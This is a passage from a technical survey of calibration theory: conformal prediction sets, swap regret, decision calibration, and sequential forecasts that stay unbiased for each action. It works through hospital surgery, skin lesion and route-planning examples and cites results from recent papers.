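One repair is to replace each round's loss with a straight line that has the same slope at the threshold the system used. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) proves that low regret on these straight-line losses ensures correct coverage on average. Low regret on them does not ensure correct coverage at each threshold.

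Ramalingam and colleagues' experiments with group-conditional adaptive conformal inference also show that a method can achieve good coverage without a useful regret bound. The method reached a 90% target within the groups much faster than MVP, which did not fully converge for some of the smaller ones. It generally did best with a step size of 1, but the standard regret bound for gradient descent gives no useful guarantee at that size because it needs a step size of about 1/√T. The experiments measured coverage by group and not by threshold, so they test neither the guarantee that only MVP offers nor the theorem about swap regret that follows.

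### Swap regret and calibrated thresholds

Swap regret makes a separate comparison for each threshold the system used. It measures how much the system could have saved by replacing every use of a threshold v with the best alternative w for those rounds, added up over all v:

swap regret = Σᵥ max over w of Σ (loss of v − loss of w),

where the inner sum runs over the rounds in which the system used v. In the example with scores of 0.5 and 1, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 would have removed the loss entirely. The swap regret after 1,000 rounds is therefore 50, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

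Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, for smooth scores, low swap regret on the pinball loss and threshold-calibrated coverage imply each other. Over the rounds in which the system used threshold v, the slope of the average loss at v is α × (share of scores below) − (1 − α) × (share above), which equals coverage minus the target. If coverage is exactly right, the slope is zero, and because the pinball loss is convex, no other threshold would have done better in those rounds. If coverage is too low, a higher threshold would have done better, and if it is too high, a lower one would have.

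To see what this implies for small errors, suppose that coverage at v is too high by e, and that the density of the scores in these rounds never exceeds U. (An even spread from 0 to 1 has a density of 1.) Lowering the threshold reduces the slope by at most U per unit, so the slope stays positive over a distance of at least e/U. The saving along the way is at least e²/(2U) per round. If the uses of v contribute R to the swap regret over n rounds, then, apart from small corrections for the spacing of the thresholds,

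e ≤ √(2UR/n).

With evenly spread scores, a regret of 5 over 1,000 uses limits the coverage error to 10 percentage points. This limit is proportional to the square root of the regret, so lowering it to 1 point requires reducing the regret to 0.05.

The reverse direction uses the same slope. If coverage at v is off by e, the slope between v and the best threshold is at most e, so the possible saving per round is at most e times the distance between them. Ramalingam and colleagues also assume a minimum density L, which keeps that distance below e/L and the saving below e²/L. Their theorems also show that low swap regret within every group corresponds to multivalid coverage.

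These conditions apply to the scores in the rounds where the system used each threshold, and the system decides which rounds those are. Added noise can limit how tightly the scores cluster, but it cannot easily ensure a minimum density. For example, if a system uses a threshold of 0.3 only for easy patients, those rounds may have hardly any scores near 1.

### Why smoothness is necessary

If every score has the same value and the system can use only a fixed list of thresholds, the nearest threshold on the list can have zero swap regret yet cover either every outcome or none. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that when the scores are spread evenly between two neighbouring thresholds on the list, every available threshold has 0% or 100% coverage, so no algorithm restricted to the list can be calibrated. Their own algorithm still keeps swap regret to the order of √T log T on any data.

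Even when the system can choose any threshold, low regret and low swap regret do not guarantee the intended coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* discusses a case in which the score is always S and the threshold in round t is S + 1/√t. Every set contains the true outcome, so coverage is 100%, but the total loss is at most 2α√T, so regret is low. Since no threshold occurs twice, swap regret cannot exceed the total loss and is also low.

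Other loss functions do not help either. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* that, in general, no increasing function of the swap regret of any loss can bound the calibration error for quantiles. They instead work on the calibration error directly, choosing at random between two neighbouring values much as MVP does. If the probability of coverage changes gradually with the threshold, the typical coverage error shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/3), even though the list of thresholds gets finer as T grows.

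The error bound derived from swap regret shrinks more slowly than MVP's. With swap regret of order √T, the inequality above gives an error of order 1/T^(1/4) for a threshold used in a fixed share of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10 percentage points after 10,000 rounds, compared with 1 point for MVP with a fixed number of buckets.

### Different situations with the same threshold

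A system that uses one threshold for everybody creates only one event, which contains every round, so threshold-calibrated coverage is the same as marginal coverage. The hospital's single threshold of 0.06 in the earlier example therefore meets the definition, despite poor coverage for surgery patients.

A system that varies its threshold can have the same problem within each bucket. Two patients may receive the same threshold even though the model assigns one a probability of malignancy near 1 and the other a probability near 0. Their prediction sets and treatments differ, but the guarantee averages over both. Multivalid coverage would separate them if the hospital had listed "probability of malignancy above 90%" as a group, but the hospital would have to know in advance that this distinction matters.

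The averaging also extends over time. If a threshold of 0.4 produces many misses among difficult patients one month, the system can use 0.4 for easier patients the next month, diluting the earlier misses and bringing the bucket's coverage back to 90%.

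## Decision calibration of forecasts

A hospital that worries about its treatments may prefer to group cases by action instead of by threshold. The theory of how to do this is well developed for probability forecasts. It replaces coverage with a requirement on the average forecast. For example, among patients whose forecasts lead to surgery, the average predicted probability of malignancy should equal the share of growths that are malignant.

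*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration. The paper considers a company that sells one forecasting model to many hospitals, which have different treatments available and weigh the outcomes differently. The company doesn't know these details, but each hospital wants assurance that it can act on the forecasts.

### Predicted and actual losses

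A forecast q assigns a probability q(y) to each of C possible outcomes y. A decision maker has K actions and a loss ℓ(y, a) for taking action a when the outcome is y. The best response to q is the action with the lowest expected loss, Σ_y q(y)ℓ(y, a). In the earlier surgery example, let q now be the probability of malignancy and the loss be minus the payoff. Monitoring then has an expected payoff of 8(1 − q) and surgery has one of 3 + 2q, so surgery is the best response when q is above 50%.

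Full calibration would make the best response safe for everyone, because outcomes would match the forecast among all the cases that receive it. But with C outcomes, the number of clearly different forecasts grows exponentially with C. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) proved in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that even telling a perfectly calibrated forecaster from a badly miscalibrated one can take a number of cases exponential in C. The data can look exactly the same for both until some forecast occurs twice.

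Decision calibration asks for less. Let p(X) be the forecast for a case with features X, Y the actual outcome, and Ŷ an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast. A forecaster is decision calibrated for K actions if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p(X)))]

for every loss ℓ with K actions and every rule δ that is the best response for some loss with K actions. The left side is the average loss that a decision maker would predict from the forecasts alone, and the right side is the average loss that actually follows. The loss and the rule vary separately, so the equation must also hold for a hospital that follows a rule suited to another hospital's losses.

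### Why this gives a guarantee for each action

For an action a and an outcome y, let r(a, y) be the average forecast error for y, counting only the cases where the rule chooses a. More precisely, each of these cases contributes 1 minus the forecast probability of y if y occurs, and 0 minus that probability if it doesn't. All other cases contribute zero, and the total is divided by the number of all cases. Then

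actual loss − predicted loss = Σₐ Σᵧ r(a, y) ℓ(y, a).

This difference has to be zero for every loss. For a loss that equals 1 if the hospital operates on a malignant growth and 0 otherwise, only one term of the sum remains, so r(surgery, malignant) must be zero. The same argument applies to every other pair of an action and an outcome. Therefore, among the cases that lead to a given action, a decision-calibrated forecast is right on average for every outcome. Conversely, if all these errors are zero, the predicted loss is correct for every ℓ.

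The argument fails if the equation only has to hold for one loss and its own best response. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss this weaker condition, called decision outcome indistinguishability, in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*. It is a single equation, so errors under different actions can offset each other. Suppose 100 patients have a 90% forecast and get surgery, but only 70 of their growths are malignant. Another 500 have a 4% forecast and get monitoring, and 15 (3%) of their growths are malignant. The forecasts overstate the payoff from surgery by 0.4 per patient and understate the payoff from monitoring by 0.08 per patient, so each error totals 40. The predicted payoff for all 600 patients is therefore correct, at 4,320, even though the forecast for the surgery patients is 20 percentage points too high.

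In practice the errors are never exactly zero, so Zhao and colleagues allow a tolerance ε. They treat the errors r(a, y) for each action as a vector and require the lengths of these vectors to add up to at most ε. Since r is an average over all cases, forecasts can meet this limit despite large errors for a rare action. In the original surgery example, 100 of 1,000 patients had a 98% forecast and 70 of them had malignant growths. If the forecasts for everyone else were correct on average, the total would be 0.04, which is within a tolerance of ε = 0.04.

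### No regret and accurate loss estimates

One consequence Zhao and colleagues draw from the definition is that a decision maker has no regret about following the best response instead of a rule suited to some other loss. The best response has the lowest predicted loss by construction, and decision calibration makes the predicted loss correct for both rules. Applying this to the other rule means pairing the decision maker's own loss with the best response for a different loss, so the definition has to let the loss and the rule vary separately.

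The guarantee for each action also rules out swap regret measured over actions instead of thresholds. Every patient in the surgery group has a forecast above 50%, so the group's average forecast is too. If that average is correct, more than half of the growths are malignant, and moving the whole group to monitoring would lower the group's payoff.

The other consequence is that a hospital can accurately estimate its average loss before any outcomes arrive, which helps when outcomes are delayed or never recorded. The estimate is also accurate for each action separately.

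Zhao and colleagues show that several older kinds of calibration are decision calibration for a restricted set of losses. Confidence calibration, for example, requires that when a model gives its most likely label a probability of 80%, that label is right 80% of the time. This is equivalent to decision calibration for someone who can either report a label or say "I don't know". The loss is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong one, and β for "I don't know", where β can be any number from 0 to 1. The best response is to report the most likely label if its probability exceeds 1 − β. The loss for "I don't know" is the same whatever the outcome, so predicted and actual losses can differ only when the person reports a label. The difference then depends on average confidence minus accuracy over the reported labels. If it is zero above every cut-off, confidence equals accuracy at every level.

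These losses treat all wrong labels alike, so they do not produce a separate guarantee for each label. Suppose a model labels 100 lesions "benign" and 100 "malignant", all with 90% confidence, and is right about 98 of the first hundred and 82 of the second. It is right 180 times out of 200, so it is confidence calibrated, but its "malignant" labels are wrong 18% of the time, not the 10% its confidence implies.

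### Recalibration when the groups keep changing

Correcting a forecast can change the action it leads to, which creates the same feedback loop as with prediction sets. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm deals with this by correcting the forecasts repeatedly:

1. It searches for the loss with K actions whose best response divides the cases into the groups with the largest total error.
2. For each of these groups, it computes the average difference between outcomes and forecasts.
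3. It adds this difference to every forecast in the group, and moves any result that is not a valid set of probabilities to the nearest valid one.
4. It repeats these steps until no division has a total error above ε.

A simplified version with one division, at 50%, shows how the process settles. Of 200 patients, 100 have a forecast of 90%, and 80 of them have malignant growths. The other 100 have a forecast of 55%, and 25 of them have malignant growths. All 200 start in the surgery group, where the average forecast is 72.5% and the true rate is 52.5%. The first correction subtracts 20 points, which lowers the forecasts to 70% and 35% and moves the second 100 patients to monitoring. The forecasts are then 10 points too low for surgery and 10 points too high for monitoring. The second correction changes them to 80% and 25%, which match the true rates.

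Every correction reduces the squared error of the forecasts, so the algorithm cannot move the same patients back and forth forever, as the thresholds in the earlier surgery example could. Shifting a group's forecasts by their average error d lowers the group's mean squared error by d², which is 0.04 for the first correction above and 0.01 for the second. While the total error is above ε, each pass lowers the overall squared error by at least ε²/K. The squared error starts at 2 or less, so the algorithm stops after at most 2K/ε² passes, or 600 for three actions and ε = 0.1.

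The squared error also guards against the trivial solution of predicting the population average for every patient, which would assign everyone the same treatment. The algorithm starts from an existing model and never increases the squared error on the calibration data.

With N independent cases, the measured total error differs from the true one by at most on the order of K^(3/2) × C/√N, for all divisions at once. The number of cases needed therefore grows polynomially with the number of outcomes, whereas for full calibration it grows exponentially. It can still be large. An accuracy of 0.1 with three actions (K = 3) and seven outcomes (C = 7) takes about 130,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. These results hold only for independent cases from one population, and forecasts for arbitrary sequences require other methods.

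The search in the first step is also hard to compute. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do the recalibration in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, even for two actions. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp divisions with soft ones, in which each case belongs partly to every action, and search by gradient descent, but they have no proof that this finds the worst division. Tang and colleagues found that the corrections for soft groups require inverting a matrix, and that the data needed to estimate the inverse can grow without limit. They stabilise the inversion and give a version whose data requirement grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ for a direct repair of the original. Their guarantee covers decision makers who choose at random, with better actions more likely, but not those who always take the best response.

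A hospital that only cares about its own decisions can avoid the search. Because it knows its losses, it knows which forecasts lead to which treatment and can check the average in each treatment group directly. With 100 surgery patients, the standard error of the malignancy rate is at most 5 percentage points.

### Skin lesions and photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2021 on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images in seven diagnostic categories. Their neural network was about 90% accurate. They used about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing, and drew 500 random loss functions with three actions each. For each function, they measured the gap between predicted and actual loss under the best response, relative to the size of the loss. They compared the algorithm with temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single number,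 and Dirichlet calibration, which fits a more flexible correction.

After temperature scaling, decision recalibration further reduced both the average and the largest gap, and by more than Dirichlet calibration did. Decision recalibration took about five passes. Accuracy rose by 0.40% on average, and the squared error fell by 0.010. In a separate example with a realistic loss and a choice of whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before recalibration and almost equal to it afterwards.

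The experiments on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, used 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing, with between 10 and 1,000 categories. The gap still shrank with 1,000 categories, but by less, and the algorithm needed more passes and overfitted more easily. Accuracy rose by 0.30% on average and the squared error fell by 0.0017. Dirichlet calibration worked with ten categories but failed badly with 1,000.

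The theory does not explain these results. For 1,000 categories and 40,000 images, the bound on the estimation error is about 26 even without its constants, although the total error can never exceed 1.42. The experiments also paired each loss with its own best response, so opposite errors under different actions can cancel out in the measured gaps. The results therefore show that hospitals could predict their overall losses better, but not how accurate the forecasts were for each action.

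### Errors that cancel within one action

Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration gives no guarantee about individual decisions, so a hospital that can trust the average over its patients still cannot promise any one patient a low expected loss. The definition also covers only rules that choose an action from the forecast alone, not rules that use the patient's features directly.

Errors can therefore cancel among patients who get the same treatment. In this example, everyone has a forecast above 50% and gets surgery:

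| Patients | Forecast | Actually malignant | Average payoff from surgery | Average payoff from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40 | 3.80 | 4.80 |
| 100 | 75% | 95 | 4.90 | 0.40 |
| All 200 | 67.5% | 135 | 4.35 | 2.60 |

The average forecast and the predicted payoff of 4.35 are both exactly right. Moving all 200 patients to monitoring would lower the average payoff, so there is no swap regret. But moving only the 100 patients with a 60% forecast would raise the overall average to 4.85.

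Decision calibration for every problem with two actions would reveal this error, because a hospital that operates only when the forecast is above 70% would separate the two groups. With two outcomes, these problems include a cut-off at every probability, so exact calibration for all of them amounts to full calibration. The same is true with more outcomes, because the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a distribution (the Cramér–Wold theorem). Decision calibration therefore needs less data than full calibration only because it tolerates small errors.

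Full calibration does not prevent cancellation either. If the model gives all 200 patients the same 67.5% forecast, it is fully calibrated, and only the patients' features distinguish the two groups. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes the same weakness for patients with a particular medical history, who may be too few to affect the overall calibration much. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within each subgroup on a list, can fix this if the list includes the right subgroup.

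Decision calibration limits dilution. In the earlier example with prediction sets, the surgery group met its coverage target by taking in 500 patients of whom only 3% had malignant growths. No decision-calibrated forecast could lead to the same decisions, because each forecast in the surgery group would have to be above 50%, but only 85 of the 600 growths, or 14%, would be malignant. Some dilution is still possible. The original 100 patients had 70 malignant growths, so a model could add about 40 of the low-risk patients, give the whole group a forecast just above 50%, and remain calibrated.

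### When the best response is the safest choice

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that a hospital shouldn't second-guess its forecasts if it knows only that they are right on average for each action. They consider every way outcomes could depend on the forecasts without violating the known calibration guarantees, and look for the decision rule with the highest average payoff in the worst case.

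For a decision-calibrated forecast, that rule is the best response. In the table, surgery for everyone has an average payoff of 4.35 for any true malignancy rates that average 67.5%. A rule that monitors the patients with a 60% forecast does better with the rates in the table, but its average payoff is only 3.85 if the forecasts are exactly right. The general proof has the same two steps. First, the best response has the same average payoff in every possible case, because that payoff depends only on the average outcome under each action. Second, the forecasts are exactly right in one of the possible cases, and no other rule can do better in that case.

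This requires one calibration condition per action, for the decision maker's own problem. Further calibration conditions do not change the safest rule, because they rule out some possible cases but never the case in which the forecasts are right. Kiyani and colleagues call this a sharp transition. The result is stronger than the absence of swap regret, which only rules out gains from replacing every use of one action with another. But the result depends on what the decision maker knows. A hospital with enough outcome records to discover the 40% rate in the table could still improve on the best response.

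With weaker guarantees, the safest rule can differ from the best response. Suppose a hospital knows only that its average forecast of 9% is correct across all its patients. The safest rule ignores the individual forecasts and monitors everybody. If the forecasts are right on average within each of several bins, the safest rule responds to the average forecast in the patient's bin.

Kiyani and colleagues also derive a rule for models whose last layer is linear and which minimise squared error. If training reaches a stationary point, the errors of such a model are uncorrelated with its forecasts, in the sense that E[p(X)(Y − p(X))] = 0, without any recalibration. They tested this rule on bike-rental and California housing data, with three levels of staffing or investment as the actions. The table shows the average payoffs:

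| Data | Rule | Ordinary test data | Outcomes chosen to hurt the best response | Outcomes chosen to hurt the robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | best response | 0.474 | 0.393 | 0.402 |
| Bike rentals | robust rule | 0.463 | 0.412 | 0.410 |
| Housing | best response | 0.216 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Housing | robust rule | 0.207 | 0.166 | 0.164 |

The robust rule did 2 to 4% worse than the best response on ordinary data and 5 to 7% better on outcomes chosen to hurt the best response. These outcomes were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often the robust rule would help in practice. It also doesn't test the main theorem, because the models were not decision calibrated. The theorem assumes exact calibration, a finite number of actions and a decision maker who cares only about the average payoff, so it doesn't cover the risk-averse decision makers for whom prediction sets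 are designed.

### How much miscalibration costs

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average distance between a forecast and the true frequency among cases with that forecast. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that it can be a poor guide to decisions. In their example, it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because the correct forecasts would lead to the same choices.

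Hu and Wu instead measure how much a decision maker would gain if every forecast were replaced by the true frequency. Their calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice the expected calibration error. Unlike swap regret, it detects the cancellation among the 200 surgery patients, because correcting the 60% forecasts to 40% changes the treatment.

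Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues found evidence for this approach in language models in *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026). They sort a model's possible responses into a few categories, such as calling a tool, asking for more information or abstaining. They correct the model's probabilities for these categories and use the corrected probabilities to choose the best response. The loss that miscalibration caused in the task strongly predicted how much this helped, while expected calibration error was mostly unrelated to the improvement. They stress that the benefit is an average over many queries and that the method does not help identify which individual responses are wrong.

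Measures that ignore decisions can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose the forecast is 50.01% on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day, and half the days are rainy. Changing every forecast to 50%, a shift of only 0.01 percentage points, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, but anyone who takes an umbrella when the original forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) traces this problem to the fact that the action changes suddenly at the threshold.

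Nobody can estimate calibration decision loss reliably from data. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example with perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, every forecast is different, so one can choose a replacement for each after seeing its outcome. The apparent loss is at least 1/9 however large the sample, although the true loss is zero. They prove that no measure can both bound the swap regret of the exact best response in every decision problem and approach zero on samples from calibrated forecasts.

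One way around this is to consider fewer corrections to the forecasts. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) measures errors over intervals of forecasts, which protects against corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order. Bairaktari and colleagues prefer to change how decision makers respond. If decision makers round each forecast before acting on it, many cases share the same rounded forecast, which makes it possible to check that forecast against the data. With simple rounding, the estimation error shrinks as 1/T^(1/3) for T cases. Their own measure, which uses soft bins, comes close to the best possible rate.

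The impossibility comes from allowing unlimited actions, so a hospital with two treatments can still check the average forecast for each. For problems with many outcomes, *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes a less demanding check that compares predicted and actual payoffs among cases with similar predicted payoffs. A hospital can use it to detect overly optimistic expectations, but it groups cases by predicted payoff and not by action. If surgery and monitoring have the same predicted payoff for some patients, an overestimate for one treatment can still cancel an underestimate for the other.

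## Sequential forecasts that are unbiased for each action chosen

The recalibration algorithm of Zhao and colleagues needs independent cases from one population. But a hospital's patients may change over time, partly because of how it treated earlier patients. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) shows how to issue forecasts one at a time so that they stay right on average across the cases where each action is chosen, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

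### Unbiasedness on a list of events

In each round t, the forecaster sees a context xₜ, such as a patient's features. It chooses a probability distribution over forecasts and draws the forecast pₜ from it. The adversary then reveals the outcome yₜ. It may base yₜ on everything that happened in earlier rounds, but it must choose yₜ without knowing which forecast was drawn in the current round. Both pₜ and yₜ are lists of d numbers. In diagnosis, pₜ gives the probabilities of d diseases, and yₜ has a 1 for the true disease and 0 for the others. In route planning, the numbers could be the delays on d roads.

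An event E gives each round a value from 0 to 1, usually just 0 or 1, based on the history, the context and the forecast itself. "The patient is over 65" is an event, and so is "this forecast leads to surgery". Forecasts have event-conditional unbiasedness if, for every event E on a list and every coordinate i,

|Σₜ E(xₜ, pₜ)(pₜ,ᵢ − yₜ,ᵢ)| ≤ α(n),

where n is the number of rounds in which E occurred and α is a function that grows more slowly than n. Dividing both sides by n gives the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome, which has to shrink as the event recurs.

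Ordinary calibration is the special case with a separate event for every possible forecast. For seven diseases and probabilities in steps of 10%, that means 8,008 events. A hospital that only wants its forecasts to be unbiased for each of its three treatments needs three events.

### Choosing each forecast

For every event and coordinate, the algorithm keeps one running total for forecasts that are too high and another for forecasts that are too low, which makes 2d|E| totals for |E| events. Each round has three steps:

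1. The algorithm gives every total a weight, with the most weight on the totals that have grown most. It uses a 2021 method by Chen, Luo and Wei for combining the advice of many experts, and treats each total as an expert.
2. It finds a distribution over forecasts that keeps the expected weighted sum of the new biases at or below 1/t, whatever outcome follows.
3. It draws a forecast from this distribution, observes the outcome and updates the totals.

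A suitable distribution always exists for the second step, even though the forecast determines which events occur and therefore which errors count. If the adversary had to announce the outcome first, the forecaster could copy it, and all the new biases would be zero whichever events the forecast triggered. The weighted sum is linear in the outcome and in the probabilities of the forecasts, so by Sion's minimax theorem a forecaster who may randomise over a fine grid of forecasts can do just as well by moving first. The allowance of 1/t covers the spacing of the grid.

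In the earlier surgery example, patients with a forecast above 50% get surgery. Suppose the two events are "surgery" and "monitoring", and forecasts have so far been too high for surgery patients and too low for monitoring patients, with weights of 2 and 1. Any fixed forecast would add to the bias under one of the two outcomes, so the algorithm randomizes, forecasting just above 50% with probability 1/3 and exactly 50% with probability 2/3. If the growth is benign, the expected weighted sum of the forecast errors is 1/3 × 2 × 0.5 − 2/3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0. If it is malignant, both signs flip and the sum is still zero.

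MVP's coin toss works similarly, but its two thresholds give nearly the same prediction set. Here the two forecasts lead to different treatments, so whether the patient has surgery is random.

The example also shows that unbiased forecasts can be uninformative. If the forecasts had been too low in both groups, the algorithm would forecast 100%, the only forecast that cannot be too low. It would do so for every patient, because neither event is defined by the patient's features. Errors in opposite directions then cancel over time, much as easy cases dilute earlier misses.

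No method can guarantee good forecasts in an absolute sense against an adversary, so Noarov and colleagues show how to match an existing model. They add events to those on which the forecaster must be unbiased. Each new event occurs when the forecaster's probability for a label falls in a particular narrow band and the model's probability for that label also falls in a particular narrow band. Over T rounds, the forecaster's total squared error then exceeds the model's by at most about T^(3/4) per label, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 rounds, this bound averages 0.1 per label per round.

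The algorithm finds the distribution quickly when the events cannot overlap, as with one hospital's treatments. It needs to consider only one candidate forecast per event, and it computes the probability of each forecast with a linear program. For overlapping events, the algorithm simulates the game between forecaster and adversary, which takes up to 2dt² steps in round t. With d = 2, that is up to 4 million steps in round 1,000.

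### The bound for a rare action

The weighting method ensures that no total grows much faster than the weighted sum. The weighted sum itself grows by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, or roughly ln T, over all T rounds. Together, these facts limit the expected bias of an event that occurs n times to the order of

ln(2d|E|T) + √(n × ln(2d|E|T)).

Noarov and colleagues summarise the average bias per occurrence as of order ln(d|E|T)/√n, which is slightly looser than the expression above divided by n.

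Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, two treatments and 10,000 patients, and set the unstated constant to 1. The logarithm is then 11.3. The average forecast can be off by up to 5 percentage points for a treatment given to 5,000 patients, 12 points for one given to 1,000, and 45 points for one given to 100. A 45-point bound is nearly useless, and below about 30 patients the bound permits any error.

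Part of this is unavoidable because the malignancy rate among 100 patients has a standard error of up to 5 points, but the 45-point bound is nine times as large.

A longer list of events raises the limit comparatively little. If 500 clinics, each choosing between two treatments, act on the same forecasts, the list has 1,000 events instead of 2, and the limit for a treatment used 5,000 times rises from 5 to about 6 points. The running time, however, grows polynomially with the number of events.

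### From unbiased forecasts to low swap regret

If the listed events are that action a was the best response, for each action a, the decision maker has low swap regret over actions. The proof assumes that the payoff u(a, y) is linear in y, as an expected payoff is in the probabilities of the outcomes. It also assumes that, for some constant L, changing every coordinate of y by at most e changes the payoff by at most Le.

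Take the nₐ rounds in which a was the best response, and consider replacing a with another action b in all of them. Because payoffs are linear, the total payoff of either action over these rounds depends only on the sum of the outcomes. Unbiasedness keeps that sum within α(nₐ) of the sum of the forecasts in every coordinate. Using forecasts in place of outcomes therefore changes each action's total payoff by at most Lα(nₐ), so

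Σ [u(b, yₜ) − u(a, yₜ)] ≤ Σ [u(b, pₜ) − u(a, pₜ)] + 2Lα(nₐ).

The decision maker chose a in these rounds because no other action had a higher predicted payoff, so every term in the sum on the right is zero or negative. Replacing a with b would therefore have gained at most 2Lα(nₐ). For a concave α, the sum of these bounds over all K actions is largest when the decision maker uses all actions equally often, so dividing by T gives an average swap regret of at most 2LKα(T/K)/T. With the algorithm's α, this bound is of order √(K ln(2d|E|T)/T), which matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

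In the surgery example, the payoff from surgery minus the payoff from monitoring is 10q − 5, where q is the probability of malignancy. Every surgery patient has a forecast above 50%. If their average forecast is 5 percentage points too high, at least 45% of their growths are malignant, so moving the whole group to monitoring would gain at most 0.5 per patient.

Swap regret is an average over all T rounds, so it can be small even when there is a serious problem with a rare action. If 100 of 10,000 patients have surgery and their average forecast is 45 points too high, each of them might have gained up to 4.5 from monitoring. Averaged over all 10,000 patients, that gain is only 0.045. So even a bias bound as loose as 45 points for the surgery group is more informative than the bound on overall swap regret.

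### Crossing actions with context

An event can depend on both the context and the forecast, so a hospital can list combinations such as "over 65 and had surgery". Twenty overlapping patient groups and two treatments give 40 events. The proof above then applies within each group, and average swap regret in a group seen in T_G rounds is of order √(K ln(2d|E|T)/T_G).

Group-conditional adaptive conformal inference cannot handle such combinations. Crossing can also separate the 200 surgery patients from earlier, whose errors cancelled out, if someone lists the event "surgery with a forecast below 70%".

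When there are too many actions to list, Noarov and colleagues use the structure of the payoffs. Suppose a driver picks a route through a network of 30 roads every day, and the delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its roads. The number of routes can be close to 2³⁰, or about a billion. The driver wants to do well on particular kinds of day, such as rainy days when the route used a toll road, and the driver's own choice partly determines which days these are.

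The forecaster predicts the delay on each road. For each kind of day, such as "the route used a toll road and it rained", it lists one event for the kind of day itself and one for each road, such as "the route used a toll road, it rained, and the route included Bridge Street". With 30 roads, ten kinds of day need 310 events. The events for individual roads make the predicted total delay of the chosen routes correct on average. The event for the kind of day does the same for any fixed alternative route, because that route would have used the same roads on all those days. The driver always took the route with the lowest predicted delay, so no fixed route could have been much better on those days.

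This guarantee is weaker than low swap regret over routes. It compares the driver's choices on rainy toll-road days with a single alternative for all of them, rather than with a separate replacement for each route used.

### Coverage for each set size

The same method produces prediction sets without a score or a threshold. The forecaster predicts a probability for each label, and a separate rule turns the probabilities into a set. One simple rule adds labels from the most to the least likely until their probabilities reach the target. It includes the last label at random, with the probability needed to meet the target exactly. With forecasts of 70%, 20% and 10% and a target of 80%, the set always contains the first label and includes the second label half of the time.

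The set would have exactly 80% coverage if the forecasts were true. To achieve this on real outcomes, the forecaster makes its forecasts unbiased on the event "the set includes this label" for each label. Predicted coverage is the sum of the included labels' forecast probabilities, and actual coverage is the sum of their actual frequencies, so the two agree in the long run.

Combining each of these events with each possible set size makes predicted and actual coverage agree among sets of the same size. With seven labels and sizes from 0 to 7, this requires 56 events. According to Noarov and colleagues, this was the first proof of coverage conditional on set size for adversarial data. Like threshold-calibrated coverage, this guarantee rules out meeting the coverage target by mixing full and empty sets.

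The bound on the error for a given set size is proportional to the number of labels and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sets of that size. With 1,000 labels, the bound is uninformative until a size has occurred millions of times.

### Staying below a long-run limit

A decision maker often has to stay within a limit as well as earn a high payoff. For example, a factory that chooses each hour whether to buy electricity, draw on its batteries or shut down may have a fixed energy budget. If it picks the best response to each forecast, it ignores that budget, because it treats every hour separately.

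*Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) extends the method to this problem. In omniprediction, a single stream of forecasts serves many decision makers, or agents, with different payoffs. Here each agent also has one or more constraint functions c(a, y), with values between −1 and 1, which are positive when action a exceeds the limit under outcome y. The sum of c over T rounds has to grow more slowly than T.

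Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can compete with the natural benchmark, the best fixed action that stays within the limit on average, when an adversary chooses the outcomes. Bechavod and colleagues therefore use two stricter benchmarks. The first allows only actions that would have met every constraint in every round. The second also allows actions that sometimes exceed a limit by chance, as long as they stay within it in expectation in every round.

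For the stricter benchmark, the agent permanently drops an action as soon as an outcome shows that it breaks a constraint, even if the agent was using a different action at the time. It then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted payoff. Each action can break a constraint at most once while in use, so the total violation is at most the number of actions, |A|, however long the process runs. This bound holds even if the forecasts are worthless, and rounds under the limit cannot offset a violation.

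For the more permissive benchmark, the agent adds up c for each action over the rounds in which it used that action. It drops the action once the total exceeds 4√(T ln(|A|NJT/δ)), where N is the number of agents, J the number of constraints and δ the accepted probability of failure. The agent is then unlikely to drop an allowed action by chance, and the total violation is at most about |A| times this threshold. For one agent with five actions, one constraint and δ = 5%, this bound is about 7,400 after 10,000 rounds, or 74% of the largest possible violation. After a million rounds, the bound falls to 8.6% of the largest possible violation.

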